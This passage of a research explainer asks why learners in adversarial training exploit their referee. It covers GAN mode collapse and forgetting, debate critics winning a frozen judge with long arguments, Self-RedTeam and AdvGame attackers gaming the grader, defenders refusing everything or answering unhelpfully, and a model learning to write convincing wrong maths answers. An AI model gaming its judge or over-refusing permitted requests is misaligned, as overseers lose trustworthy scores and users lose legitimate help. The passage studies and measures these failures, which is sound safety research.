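The bound follows from the chain rule. The slope of log(1 − D) is, apart from its sign, the slope of D divided by 1 − D. Near a fake, the perfect discriminator has score 0 and slope 0, so the real one has a slope of at most ε and a value of 1 − D of at least 1 − ε. With M = 1, the gradient is below 1 when ε is 0.5, below 0.11 when ε is 0.1, and below about 0.001 when ε is 0.001. (The formula sets only a ceiling, so a poor discriminator doesn't guarantee a large or useful gradient.)

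To check this, they trained a standard image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even against the 25-pass generator, whose samples looked remarkably good. In what they call the best case, the generator's gradients shrank by a factor of 100,000 after 4,000 discriminator steps.

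Freezing the generator is an extreme case of unequal speed, since the discriminator takes 4,000 steps and the generator takes none. But the same thing can happen when both are learning. *An Advanced Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis under Limited Data* (2025) uses a GAN to create extra training data for detecting machine faults. Under conventional training, the discriminator's loss quickly fell below 0.02 and the generator failed to converge.

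Nobody has exploited anything here, since the discriminator is right almost every time.

### When the generator gets ahead

If the discriminator stays fixed while the generator learns, the generator's best strategy is to find the image with the highest score and produce it every time. One image that scores 0.9, repeated, earns a higher average than a thousand different images that each score 0.8. Goodfellow and colleagues warned about this in the original paper, where they called it "the Helvetica scenario" and said that the generator must not train too much without updates to the discriminator. Researchers now call it **mode collapse**. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines it as covering only a few modes (clusters of similar data) while still fooling a weak discriminator.

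*Image Modeling* (2026) attributes the lack of a penalty for repetition to the fact that the discriminator scores each sample separately. No single image shows that the generator has made it ten thousand times. This is right for a discriminator that has stopped learning, but one that keeps up can penalise repetition indirectly. For example, if the ten digits are equally common in a dataset and the generator draws only perfect 1s, then 1s make up 10% of the real images and 100% of the fakes. The optimal discriminator therefore gives a 1 a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. If the discriminator is out of date and still gives 1s a score of 0.5, the generator can keep drawing them. In this example, the generator can exploit the discriminator only while the discriminator lags behind, as the speed view predicts.

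But a limited discriminator may never catch up. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) cites an earlier theoretical result that, for a discriminator of finite size, the training objective can come close to its optimum even though the generator produces very little variety. More training won't help in that case because the cause is the discriminator's capacity.

### Forgetting, and what "discriminator collapse" means

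The discriminator can also forget how to detect earlier fakes, because the only fakes it trains on are the generator's current ones. *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) demonstrated this with real data in eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generator bunched its points in one small region. The discriminator learned to give that region low scores and gave high scores to the areas away from it, whether or not they contained real data. When the generator moved, the discriminator moved its low scores too, and by step 3,500 it classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. The generator kept moving around the circle indefinitely.

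*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) attributes the same cycle to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones. On this account, the generator returns to an old trick because the discriminator no longer detects it.

These experiments are hard to explain as a simple race between the two networks. Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that when the fakes are bunched together far from the real data, the discriminator can easily separate the two and so learns little about what real data looks like. It is then accurate but still gives the generator bad directions. A developer who looked only at the two losses might slow the discriminator down, when its real problem is that it forgets what it learned earlier.

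"Discriminator collapse" has no settled meaning. Some people use it for a discriminator whose loss falls to nearly zero, and others for one that no longer separates real from fake in any useful way. The two need opposite treatment, so it is clearer to name the failure itself:

| Failure | Discriminator's verdicts | Effect on the generator | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect discriminator | Almost always right | Gradient vanishes | No |
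| Mode collapse | Accept a few repeated outputs | High scores for little variety | Yes, while the outputs keep scoring well |
| Forgetting | Accept old fakes again | Returns to outputs that had stopped working | Yes, if it profits from them |
| Success | No better than chance | Matches the real data | No |

### Changing the speeds

The most direct remedy is to give one network more updates or a higher learning rate, but practitioners don't agree on which. The training procedure for one well-known variant, set out in *Image Generation Models* (2026), updates the discriminator several times for each generator step. *Enabling Fast and Accurate Neutral Atom Readout through Image Denoising* (2025) does the reverse, and updates the discriminator less often in order to reduce collapse. It also softens the discriminator's labels to 0.9 for real and 0.1 for fake, so that it doesn't become overconfident.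 (That generator cleans up a given image instead of inventing one from noise, which probably leaves it less room to collapse.)

Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019), in *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why no single ratio of discriminator to generator training works everywhere. A well-trained discriminator is the obvious cure for mode collapse, but it also makes gradients vanish. They report that extra generator updates have limited benefits and often cause other instabilities. BEGAN, one design they describe, adjusts the balance during training to target a set ratio between the discriminator's errors on generated and real images. A ratio that stabilizes training may still leave the generator collapsed. Thanh-Tung and Tran cite earlier work of their own in which this happened with unequal learning rates.

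### Changing what the generator learns from

Most of the later remedies change the training signal rather than the learning speeds. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed one, known as the non-saturating loss, in which the generator maximises log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))). The two objectives have the same equilibrium but different slopes. When the discriminator gives a fake a score of 0.01, the slope with respect to that score is about 1 in magnitude for the original objective and 100 for the non-saturating one, so the generator gets a much stronger signal when it is doing badly.

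Arjovsky and Bottou found two drawbacks, the first of which is instability. The slope of log D is the discriminator's slope divided by its score. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, both are close to 0 and mostly error, so the result is sometimes enormous. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, the updates have infinite variance. In their experiment, the gradients grew as the discriminator improved, and following them made the samples noticeably worse.

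The non-saturating loss matters more for the speed view. Arjovsky and Bottou show that with an optimal discriminator, its updates follow the gradient of KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g). The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the generator heavily for unrealistic images and very little for leaving out parts of the data. The loss can therefore lead the generator to drop modes even when the discriminator is fully up to date.

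Another approach replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution's mass onto the other's, where work is the amount of mass times the distance it moves. If all the real data sits at 0 and all the fakes sit at 5, the Wasserstein distance is 5. It falls to 1 if the fakes move to 1, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 until they reach 0. With the Wasserstein distance, the generator's loss therefore falls as its fakes get closer to the real data.

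In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator gives a score instead of a probability, and researchers usually call it a critic (unrelated to the critic in debate). *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) explains that the critic must be a Lipschitz function, meaning that its score can't change faster than a fixed rate as the image changes. This rules out the sudden jump between two flat regions that a perfect classifier would use. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) that critics with constraints of this kind can generally train for many steps without making the gradient vanish. This suggests that a fast-learning referee is harmful mainly when its judgments are all-or-nothing.

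Wasserstein GANs need more computation when the critic takes several steps per generator step, and their designers can enforce the Lipschitz condition only approximately. Thanh-Tung and Tran also cite a proof that the original Wasserstein GAN can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

Gradient penalties enforce a similar smoothness by charging the discriminator for unsuitable slopes. The version called WGAN-GP pulls the size of the slope towards 1, while the R1 and R2 penalties pull it towards 0:

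R1 = (γ/2) × E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over real images; R2 = the same average over generated images

Here ∇D(x) is the slope of the discriminator's output at image x, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising slopes can help even though the original problem was a lack of them, because R1 and R2 have roughly the same effect as adding random noise to the real and generated images. Noise thickens the two thin surfaces until they overlap, so the discriminator can no longer separate them perfectly. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed adding the noise itself.

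The target slope of 0 matters at the end of training because, once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat so that nothing pushes the generator away again. WGAN-GP still penalises slopes other than 1, which prevents training from settling. Penalties also seem to reduce forgetting. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiments with handwritten digits, all the penalised versions kept real images at local peaks of the discriminator's score, and for many images the generator stopped switching from one digit to another.

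### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined both penalties with a relativistic loss, an idea that Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced. An ordinary discriminator asks whether an image is real. A relativistic one compares a real image with a fake and estimates which is more realistic. The loss becomes

L = E[f(D(G(z)) − D(x))], with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

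where D is now an unrestricted score. The generator wants the difference to be large and the discriminator wants it to be small. Jolicoeur-Martineau's argument was that half the images in each batch are fake, so if the fakes start to look more real, the discriminator should become less sure about the others.

Huang and colleagues use the relativistic loss mainly against mode collapse. Under the ordinary loss, one boundary can separate all the real images from all the fakes, and the generator can succeed by moving every fake just past the nearest part of it. Under the relativistic loss, the discriminator compares each fake with a randomly chosen real image, so it in effect has to maintain a boundary around every real image, and the generator can no longer succeed by moving every fake past one easy part. They cite a proof that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this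 sort and the relativistic loss has none.

A good destination doesn't guarantee that training gets there, and Huang and colleagues prove that the relativistic loss doesn't always converge by itself. With R1 or R2 added, they prove that it converges locally. If both networks start close enough to the equilibrium and the learning rates are small enough, any small disturbance dies away. The proof doesn't apply to the start of training, when the networks are far from equilibrium, and this gap turned out to matter. They tested small networks on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image:

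| Loss | Penalties | Kinds of image produced | KL divergence from the real mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Relativistic | R1 | Training diverged | – |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

The relativistic loss with R1 alone has the local guarantee but still failed, because the discriminator's slopes exploded on the fakes, where R1 has no effect. The third row is the most relevant to exploitation. Training was stable, so neither network had got far ahead of the other, but the generator still left out 307 of the 1,000 kinds of image. The last two rows used the same two penalties, so the difference in their results came from how the discriminator made its comparison.

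This stability let Huang and colleagues drop earlier tricks and modernise the networks. They measured the resulting model, R3GAN, by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are closer to real ones. R3GAN scored 2.75 on a standard set of face images, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the model they started from. On small images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it scored 2.09. Its recall on those images, roughly the share of the variety in real images that the generator can produce, was 0.59. That is slightly below the 0.63 or so of many diffusion models, which now dominate image generation. They had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

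### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Steady losses don't show whether either player could still improve. A more direct measure is how much each would gain by retraining while the other is held fixed. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains image models through self-play, uses the standard version, called the duality gap, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026), a paper on estimating how much information a channel carries, adds the two possible gains and calls the sum the game gap. If one player could raise the objective from 0.50 to 0.60 and the other could lower it from 0.50 to 0.48, the gap is 0.12. The separate gains are more useful for the speed view because they show that the first player is further behind its best reply. However, those best replies have to be found, and a short or unsuccessful retraining run will make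 the gap look too small.

Xia, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *UCD*, propose a test that needs less computation, for GANs that generate images of a requested class. The discriminator in these GANs sees each image with a label. They argue that near equilibrium it should score a real image highest when the label is right, so they try every label and count how often the right one ranks near the top. With an enhanced version of R3GAN on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the right label was in the top three only about 10% of the time and in the top ten about 20%, compared with 0.3% and 1% for random guessing. By this test, even one of the best current GANs is far from equilibrium.

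They then stopped giving the discriminator the label and trained it to work out the class itself. With a further loss that makes its features more robust, the two figures rose to 40% and 55%. This is weak evidence of a better equilibrium, because the new discriminator is trained on the task that the test measures. The theory behind the test is also weak at a perfect equilibrium, where neither the data nor the generator pairs a picture of a dog with the label "teapot", so nothing determines what score the discriminator should give that pair. The image quality is better evidence. Removing the label improved R3GAN's FID from 2.09 to 1.80, and the best version of the enhanced model reached 1.47.

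### Collapse that survives stable training

Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, describe a subtler failure, in which a generator can produce outputs in every region of the data but still send many different noise inputs to nearly the same output within a region. They measure this with coverage, the fraction of real examples that have generated ones close by, alongside recall. On data spread evenly around a ring, adding R1 to an ordinary GAN raised recall from 0.754 to 0.948, but coverage only from 0.336 to 0.372. The generator could reach nearly the whole ring, but most of its outputs fell on a few short stretches. R3GAN's relativistic loss didn't fix the problem in their synthetic tests either.

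Their remedy adds a network that learns to identify which noise input in the batch produced each generated sample. It can't do this when many inputs give the same output, and the generator is then penalized. Coverage on the ring rose to 0.851. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it rose from 0.637 to 0.731 when training used no data augmentation (altered copies of the images). With augmentation, which is common practice, it rose only from 0.780 to 0.784, so the failure may matter less in well-run image training than one would expect from the ring. Lin and colleagues think that augmentation hides the underlying tendency instead of removing it.

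Either way, learning speed doesn't easily explain the result. The discriminator had enough time and stability to learn, but the generator still produced repetition that the adversarial loss didn't penalise.

### Equal training in debate

Debate is a sharper test of this view because both players can exploit the judge and the experimenter can give them equal training. In the Gemini experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer and critic share one set of weights and each gets roughly half of every batch, so neither has a larger network, a higher learning rate or noticeably more examples. Yet without a word limit, the critic came to win almost every problem, so learning speed can't be the whole cause if it means the amount or rate of training.

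A defender of the speed view could reply that players can learn at different rates from the same amount of training. Writing at length is probably easier to learn than solving harder mathematics problems, so the critic may well have improved its reward faster from the same number of updates. But this explanation depends on the judge's preference for longer arguments. If "the faster learner" just means the player whose reward rises first, the view is also true by definition, so it makes no predictions.

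Kenton and colleagues measured when each role stopped improving, in a run with a 100-word limit on critiques. They played each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and the reverse. The critic made clear progress for about the first 25% of training, and the proposer for longer, about the first 40%. The judge's agreement with the truth held up. The run can't show what happens when the critic takes over, because the critic didn't take over with the word limit in place.

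The judge in these experiments is also frozen. In a GAN, relative speed matters largely because the referee is one of the two learners and can close a loophole if it learns quickly enough. A frozen judge can't do this, so the proposer and critic both learn faster than the referee, and we can't tell from that alone which of them will exploit it. A direct test would keep the judge and the rules the same and vary the critic's share of each batch, for example from 10% to 90%. If the faster learner wins, a critic with a small enough share should lose its advantage to the proposer. If the critic still ends up winning nearly every problem, but takes longer to get there, then speed affects when the judge is exploited but not which player exploits it.

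## The view that the payoffs decide

A third explanation treats payoffs as the main cause. On this view, a player learns to exploit the referee when an easy behavior earns as much as real success and the referee can't tell the two apart. Turn order and learning speed matter less, since they mostly affect how soon a player finds the easy behavior. In the Gemini debates of Kenton and colleagues, for example, the proposer and critic got equal training, but the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

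Automated red-teaming is a good test of this view because both roles have a shortcut. The defender can refuse everything, and the attacker can write prompts that the referee counts as successful attacks even though they reveal no real weakness.

### What Self-RedTeam rewards

Liu and colleagues designed a game called Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The model reasons privately before it writes in each role. The attacker disguises a seed request, and the defender receives only the disguised prompt. The referee is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters. Half of the 26,000 seed requests are harmful and half are harmless.

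The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmful, and another depending on whether it refused when it should have. If both amounts are one point, the rewards are:

| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless, and not a refusal | +2 | −2 |
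| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also earns a reward if its disguised prompt has the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed.

If half the prompts are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages one point, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts and answers the rest earns two. The harmless seeds make blanket refusal the worse strategy, but only if the defender can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If the prompts were perfectly disguised, answering every prompt in full would average zero, because half the answers would be harmful, while refusing everything would still average one.

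The model can also exploit these rewards by giving useless answers to harmless requests. Such an answer earns the full two points because it is neither harmful nor a refusal. After self-play alone, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues prevented this by also training the model on its original version's answers to ordinary requests, and the win rate was then 38.1%. However, the payoffs can't be the whole reason for the fall, because a version that played without private reasoning kept a win rate of 37.7%.

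With the extra training included, Self-RedTeam made all five of the models tested considerably safer. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 49% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 68% to 21% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models still answered 98% and 94% of the collection's harmless prompts, down from 99% and 98%. The gains were smaller against attackers that adapt to the model. An automated attack that runs over several turns of conversation succeeded against the Qwen model 80% of the time, down from 88%.

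### A guarantee of safety, but not of usefulness

The proof that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium assumes that a bare refusal scores zero. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, accept the proof but show that the same assumption allows a useless defender. In their version of the game, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and any other safe answer scores 0 or more depending on how helpful it is. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score.

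Suppose a safe, helpful answer earns 0.5, and the defender's attempt to help has a chance p of being safe. Its expected score is

0.5 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 1.5p − 1

Answering gains more than it loses on average only if p is greater than two thirds. At a 60% chance of being safe, answering loses 0.1 on average, so the defender does better by refusing. At 80%, answering gains 0.2. The threshold depends on how much the referee rewards a helpful answer. If the reward were 1, the defender would need only a 50% chance of being safe, but if it were 0.1, the defender would need about 91%.

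If the attacker sends only prompts on which the defender's chance of being safe is below two thirds, the defender does best by always refusing. The attacker can't gain by changing its prompts, because a defender that always refuses scores zero on every prompt. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

Another equilibrium has an ideal defender, which La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle. It gives the best possible safe answer to every prompt, so it scores above zero on harmless requests and zero on malicious ones, where no safe answer scores higher than a refusal. The attacker's goal is to minimize the defender's score, so it sends only malicious prompts.

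The defender's average reward is zero at both equilibria. In both, the attacker sends only prompts for which no response is better than refusing. The useless defender and the ideal one differ only on requests that the attacker has stopped sending, so a developer who watched the rewards settle couldn't tell which one training had produced.

This argument applies most directly to the game in the proof. In the game that Liu and colleagues actually trained, the seeds keep supplying harmless requests, and refusing them costs points. La Malfa and colleagues' own tests of the resulting Qwen models suggest that this mostly worked. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share that the models answered fell from 96.0% to 93.2% for the smallest model, from 91.2% to 88.8% for the middle one and from 98.4% to 96.8% for the largest. That is some over-refusal, but nothing like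 a collapse. (La Malfa and colleagues also object to training both roles in one set of weights, which is a separate matter from the payoffs.)

The Llama model came closer to the bad equilibrium. When it played without private reasoning, it answered only 53% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 94% for the full method. The reward for refusing was the same in both cases, which counts against the view that payoffs decide everything. Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery to private reasoning. Extra training on ordinary answers, which the full method also includes, may have contributed too.

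### Attacks that score without finding a weakness

The attacker's shortcuts are more varied. Wallace and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-Red, report several that they had to block. For attacks meant to get past a model's refusals, the referee scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. An attacker can raise that score by putting the forbidden content in its own prompt and asking for a superficial change, such as a translation. The answer contains harmful material but gives the user almost no new information. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, along with prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

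When the defender uses tools, the attacker can cheat by changing something that a real adversary couldn't reach. A criminal might control part of a web page that the defender reads, for example, but not the search tool that fetched it. Wallace and colleagues use both ordinary code and language models to check that each attack changes only what a real adversary could.

The problem also occurs outside OpenAI's system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of automated attacks on published defenses, found that attackers often raised their score without showing that a defense was weak.

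Liu and colleagues saw another version when they trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker's success rate stayed high, but only about 60% of its prompts kept the seed's label. The rewards may explain this. Suppose the attacker is given a harmless seed, and the reward for keeping the label is also worth one point. If it replaces the request with a harmful one that this defender is known to answer, it loses two points for changing the label (from +1 to −1) and gains four in the game (from −2 to +2). The defender's weakness is real, but the attacker has abandoned the task of making a harmless request look suspicious.

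The same attacker's prompts also became less varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort them into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% fell under one. The attacker kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when the seeds had nothing to do with them. By a measure that gives less weight to rarely used tactics, it used 1.9 tactics, compared with 4.6 for the attacker trained in self-play. The faithfulness reward couldn't prevent this because it checks only whether a prompt is still harmful or still harmless, not whether it still asks for the same thing.

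Wallace and colleagues similarly found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in early runs with a single defender. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped, because the attacker had to probe each one for its own weakness.

An attacker that keeps using the same tactic is exploiting the referee only if the referee counts false successes. If the tactic really works every time, the referee is right to count each success, and the attacker is just beating a weak opponent.

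False successes probably matter more as defenders improve. Suppose the referee wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. If half of all attacks really work, only about 1% of the recorded successes are false. If only 1% of attacks really work, about half of the recorded successes are false, so the attacker earns about as much reward from the referee's mistakes as from real weaknesses. In a small example of this, Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, and human inspection showed that the only recorded success was a grading error.

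### How the two shortcuts show up in the data

| | Attacker takes a shortcut | Defender takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded attack success | Stays high or rises | Falls towards zero |
| Typical text | One tactic repeated, or prompts that have drifted from the seed | Stock refusals, or safe answers that don't help |
| The referee's mistake | Counts an empty attack as a success | Counts an unhelpful answer as a success |
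| Useful checks | Faithfulness to the seed, number of tactics, inspection by people | Share of harmless requests answered, general helpfulness |

The defender's shortcut is easier to miss because it improves the figure that safety researchers most often report. Paulus and colleagues compared several defenses, including LifelongSA, an earlier method that alternates between training an attacker and a defender. Attacks on LifelongSA succeeded less than 2% of the time on every safety test they report, but it answered only 11% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

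Many refusals are correct, so counting them isn't enough to identify reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge that checks individual answers for reward hacking. The judge compares each response with a reference answer to the same request and labels it as hacking if, for example, it refuses where the reference gives a normal answer, falls back on a short template, or is safe but less helpful than the reference. A correct refusal of a risky request doesn't count as hacking.

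Liu and colleagues considered whether their defender had merely learned to score well with WildGuard, and they give three reasons to think it hadn't. A model trained with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, still did well when graded by WildGuard. Attacks also succeeded less often when graded by judges not used in training, and the model improved on tests that come with their own labels. This is good evidence against a trick that works only on WildGuard, but weaker evidence against over-refusal, because all of those judges would also count a refusal as safe. When Qwen3Guard replaced WildGuard in training, eight of the eleven measures improved, one stayed level, and the two that measure answers to harmless requests got slightly worse.

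### Closing the shortcuts

The simplest way to stop a defender from refusing everything is to reward it for answering harmless requests. Self-RedTeam does this through its refusal reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses a separate helpfulness score for harmless requests, which measures how well the answer fits the request and how detailed it is, so a bland reply scores lower than a good one. GPT-Red's defenders also have to finish their original task, so where a program can check that task, a defender can't do well by refusing. All these methods need harmless requests that are hard to distinguish from harmful ones, because easy examples teach the defender to recognise only easy cases.

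For attackers, *Learning to Attack and Defend* multiplies scores together instead of adding them. A judge gives the defender's answer 0 to 10 for how well it fits the original goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and the score for the attack is

a × (c + d) / 200

A harmful and detailed answer to the wrong question, with scores of 1, 9 and 9, earns 1 × 18 / 200 = 0.09. A plain average of the three scores, divided by 10, would give 0.63. The same answer to the right question, with scores of 9, 9 and 9, earns 0.81. The attacker's prompt has its own score, which is also multiplied by faithfulness to the goal, so drifting to an easier goal earns almost nothing. The judge's accuracy therefore matters more, because a mistake about faithfulness now affects the whole reward.

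Novelty rewards address the loss of variety more directly. La Malfa and colleagues describe earlier work by Hong and colleagues, whose attacker earns reward both for success and for prompts unlike those it has already tried. If one tactic produces 86% of the attacks, each further use of it earns less reward. However, nonsense is also unlike earlier prompts, so without a check on quality, the attacker can earn the novelty reward by writing nonsense. Measures of variety can have the same problem. In Self-RedTeam, the self-play attacks were much less predictable to the base model than those of the attacker trained alone, but strange text is also unpredictable, so the count of tactics is better evidence of real variety.

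### AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues go further and drop the zero-sum game, in which an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. The attacker succeeds when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish counts as neither compliance nor deflection, so the attacker no longer succeeds by causing it.

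The attacker writes two prompts from each seed request. The judge first checks whether each one keeps the seed's meaning, which is stricter than Self-RedTeam's check of its label. A faithful prompt always beats an unfaithful one, and if both are unfaithful, neither player learns from them. The defender then writes two answers to each faithful prompt, and the judge picks the better one. To decide which prompt was the better attack, the judge compares the two winning answers. The attacker therefore has to beat the defender's better answer rather than an unlucky one. Training makes the winning text more likely and the losing text less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

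Paulus and colleagues show that an idealised version of the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium, so the ambiguity that La Malfa and colleagues found doesn't arise. The equilibrium still depends on the judge's preferences, and real training may not reach it.

They also tested a variant with the same opposed goals in which the judge scores each answer separately. It trains with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the scores of several attempts. All figures are percentages:

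| Model and training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 100.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame, comparisons | 4.7 | 8.5 | 94.4 |
| AdvGame, separate scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 98.8 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 72.8 |
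| AdvGame, comparisons | 7.4 | 6.4 | 69.9 |
| AdvGame, separate scores | 1.7 | 1.5 | 45.6 |

With Qwen, AdvGame stopped most of the attacks that still worked against Self-RedTeam and refused only four percentage points more of the harmless requests. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of answers to difficult requests, rose from 55.5 to 61.3.

The Llama results fit the payoff view much less well. The payoffs were the same, but the model stopped complying with 30% of the harmless prompts, and the GRPO variant stopped complying with more than half. That variant also had the lowest attack success in the table, as would be expected of a defender that refuses anything suspicious. Paulus and colleagues attribute the refusals to the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to produce enough difficult harmless prompts. If so, how well a payoff for helpfulness works depends on how well the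 attacker gives the defender chances to earn it.

The Self-RedTeam row for Llama suggests the same thing. Paulus and colleagues trained that model from the public code, and it answered 73% of the harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues' own Llama model answered 94% in what appears to be the same test. The grading differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but two models trained with the same game seem to refuse at quite different rates.

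### Are pairwise verdicts harder to exploit?

Paulus and colleagues chose comparisons over scores partly because they expected comparisons to be harder to exploit. Language models are poor at giving consistent scores. An answer that gets 6 in one context may get 8 in another, and a player can learn to produce whatever raises the score. Asking only which of two answers is better avoids the need for a consistent scale.

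To test this, Paulus and colleagues kept the rest of AdvGame the same but had the judge score the two answers separately, with the higher score winning. For Qwen, successful attacks rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 61.3 to 56.3. Both safety and helpfulness got worse, so a change in how often the model refused doesn't fully explain the difference. They see this as support for the idea that separate scores are easier to exploit, though they don't claim it holds everywhere. They didn't measure the judge's agreement with ground truth during training, so noisy scores could have caused these results without any exploitation.

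Another change that Paulus and colleagues tested had an even larger effect. AdvGame normally generates its training text with a running average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes. When they used the latest version instead, the share of attacks that succeeded on WildJailbreak rose to 49.5%, even though the payoffs and the pairwise judge were unchanged.

Kenton and colleagues got the opposite result in mathematics. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and asked it to choose the better one. The chosen solution earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with a wrong one. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge graded one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The experiment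 was preliminary, but the comparison was fair because both versions used the same problems and about the same number of judgments.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. In AdvGame the judge was much larger than the players, with 32 billion parameters for the Qwen models and 70 billion for the Llama models. In the mathematics experiment the judge was weaker than the model it graded, and there was no opponent to point out mistakes. Kenton and colleagues could also check for exploitation against an answer key, while Paulus and colleagues inferred it from how safe and helpful the finished model was.

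Comparing pairs of answers also suits safety tasks better than mathematics. One deflection can be somewhat better than another, so nearly every comparison gives useful information about safety. A final answer in mathematics is either right or wrong. If a model solves 70% of its problems and its two attempts are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. In those 58% of cases, the judge must still pick a winner and can only do so on style, length or confidence. Two attempts at one problem usually succeed or fail together more often than this, so the real share is probably higher. In most comparisons, then, the model gets a full reward for being more persuasive, even if the judge never prefers a wrong solution to a right one.

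## The view that the referee's own errors decide, whoever plays

According to the fourth explanation, any player will find the referee's errors given enough training, and the players' roles matter only because each role benefits from a different kind of error. If so, a developer could predict which player will exploit the referee by finding out which kind of error the referee is more prone to make.

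Most of the evidence comes from experiments with one player and a judge. These experiments have no opponent, so neither turn order nor a race between players can explain the exploitation.

### A model that grades its own work

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each model wrote four answers to each question and graded them itself, without seeing the correct answer. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou calls this self-play, although the model's second role is referee, not opponent. The main model, with 4 billion parameters, had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. This kept its accuracy near 20%, which left many wrong answers that the referee could mistakenly accept.

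Zhou also compared every final answer with the dataset's answer key, which neither the judge nor the training algorithm saw. Over two rounds of training, the share of its own test answers that the model accepted as judge rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The same model wrote and graded the answers, so it might simply have become a more lenient grader. Zhou checked this by having the original model grade the answers to 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers had become more convincing. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy barely changed.

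Zhou argues that a judge shown a finished answer rates how plausible it looks instead of working out whether it is right. Some wrong answers look right, and training steers the model towards them. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly laid out, contained arithmetic errors and were, on average, shorter than the earlier ones. They didn't rely on length, or on anything like the impersonation that Kenton and colleagues saw in their lone proposer.

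*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a typical example from a similar experiment with separate, frozen judges. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out the individual totals of 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the main experiment accepted the answer.

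### Other judges and panels of judges

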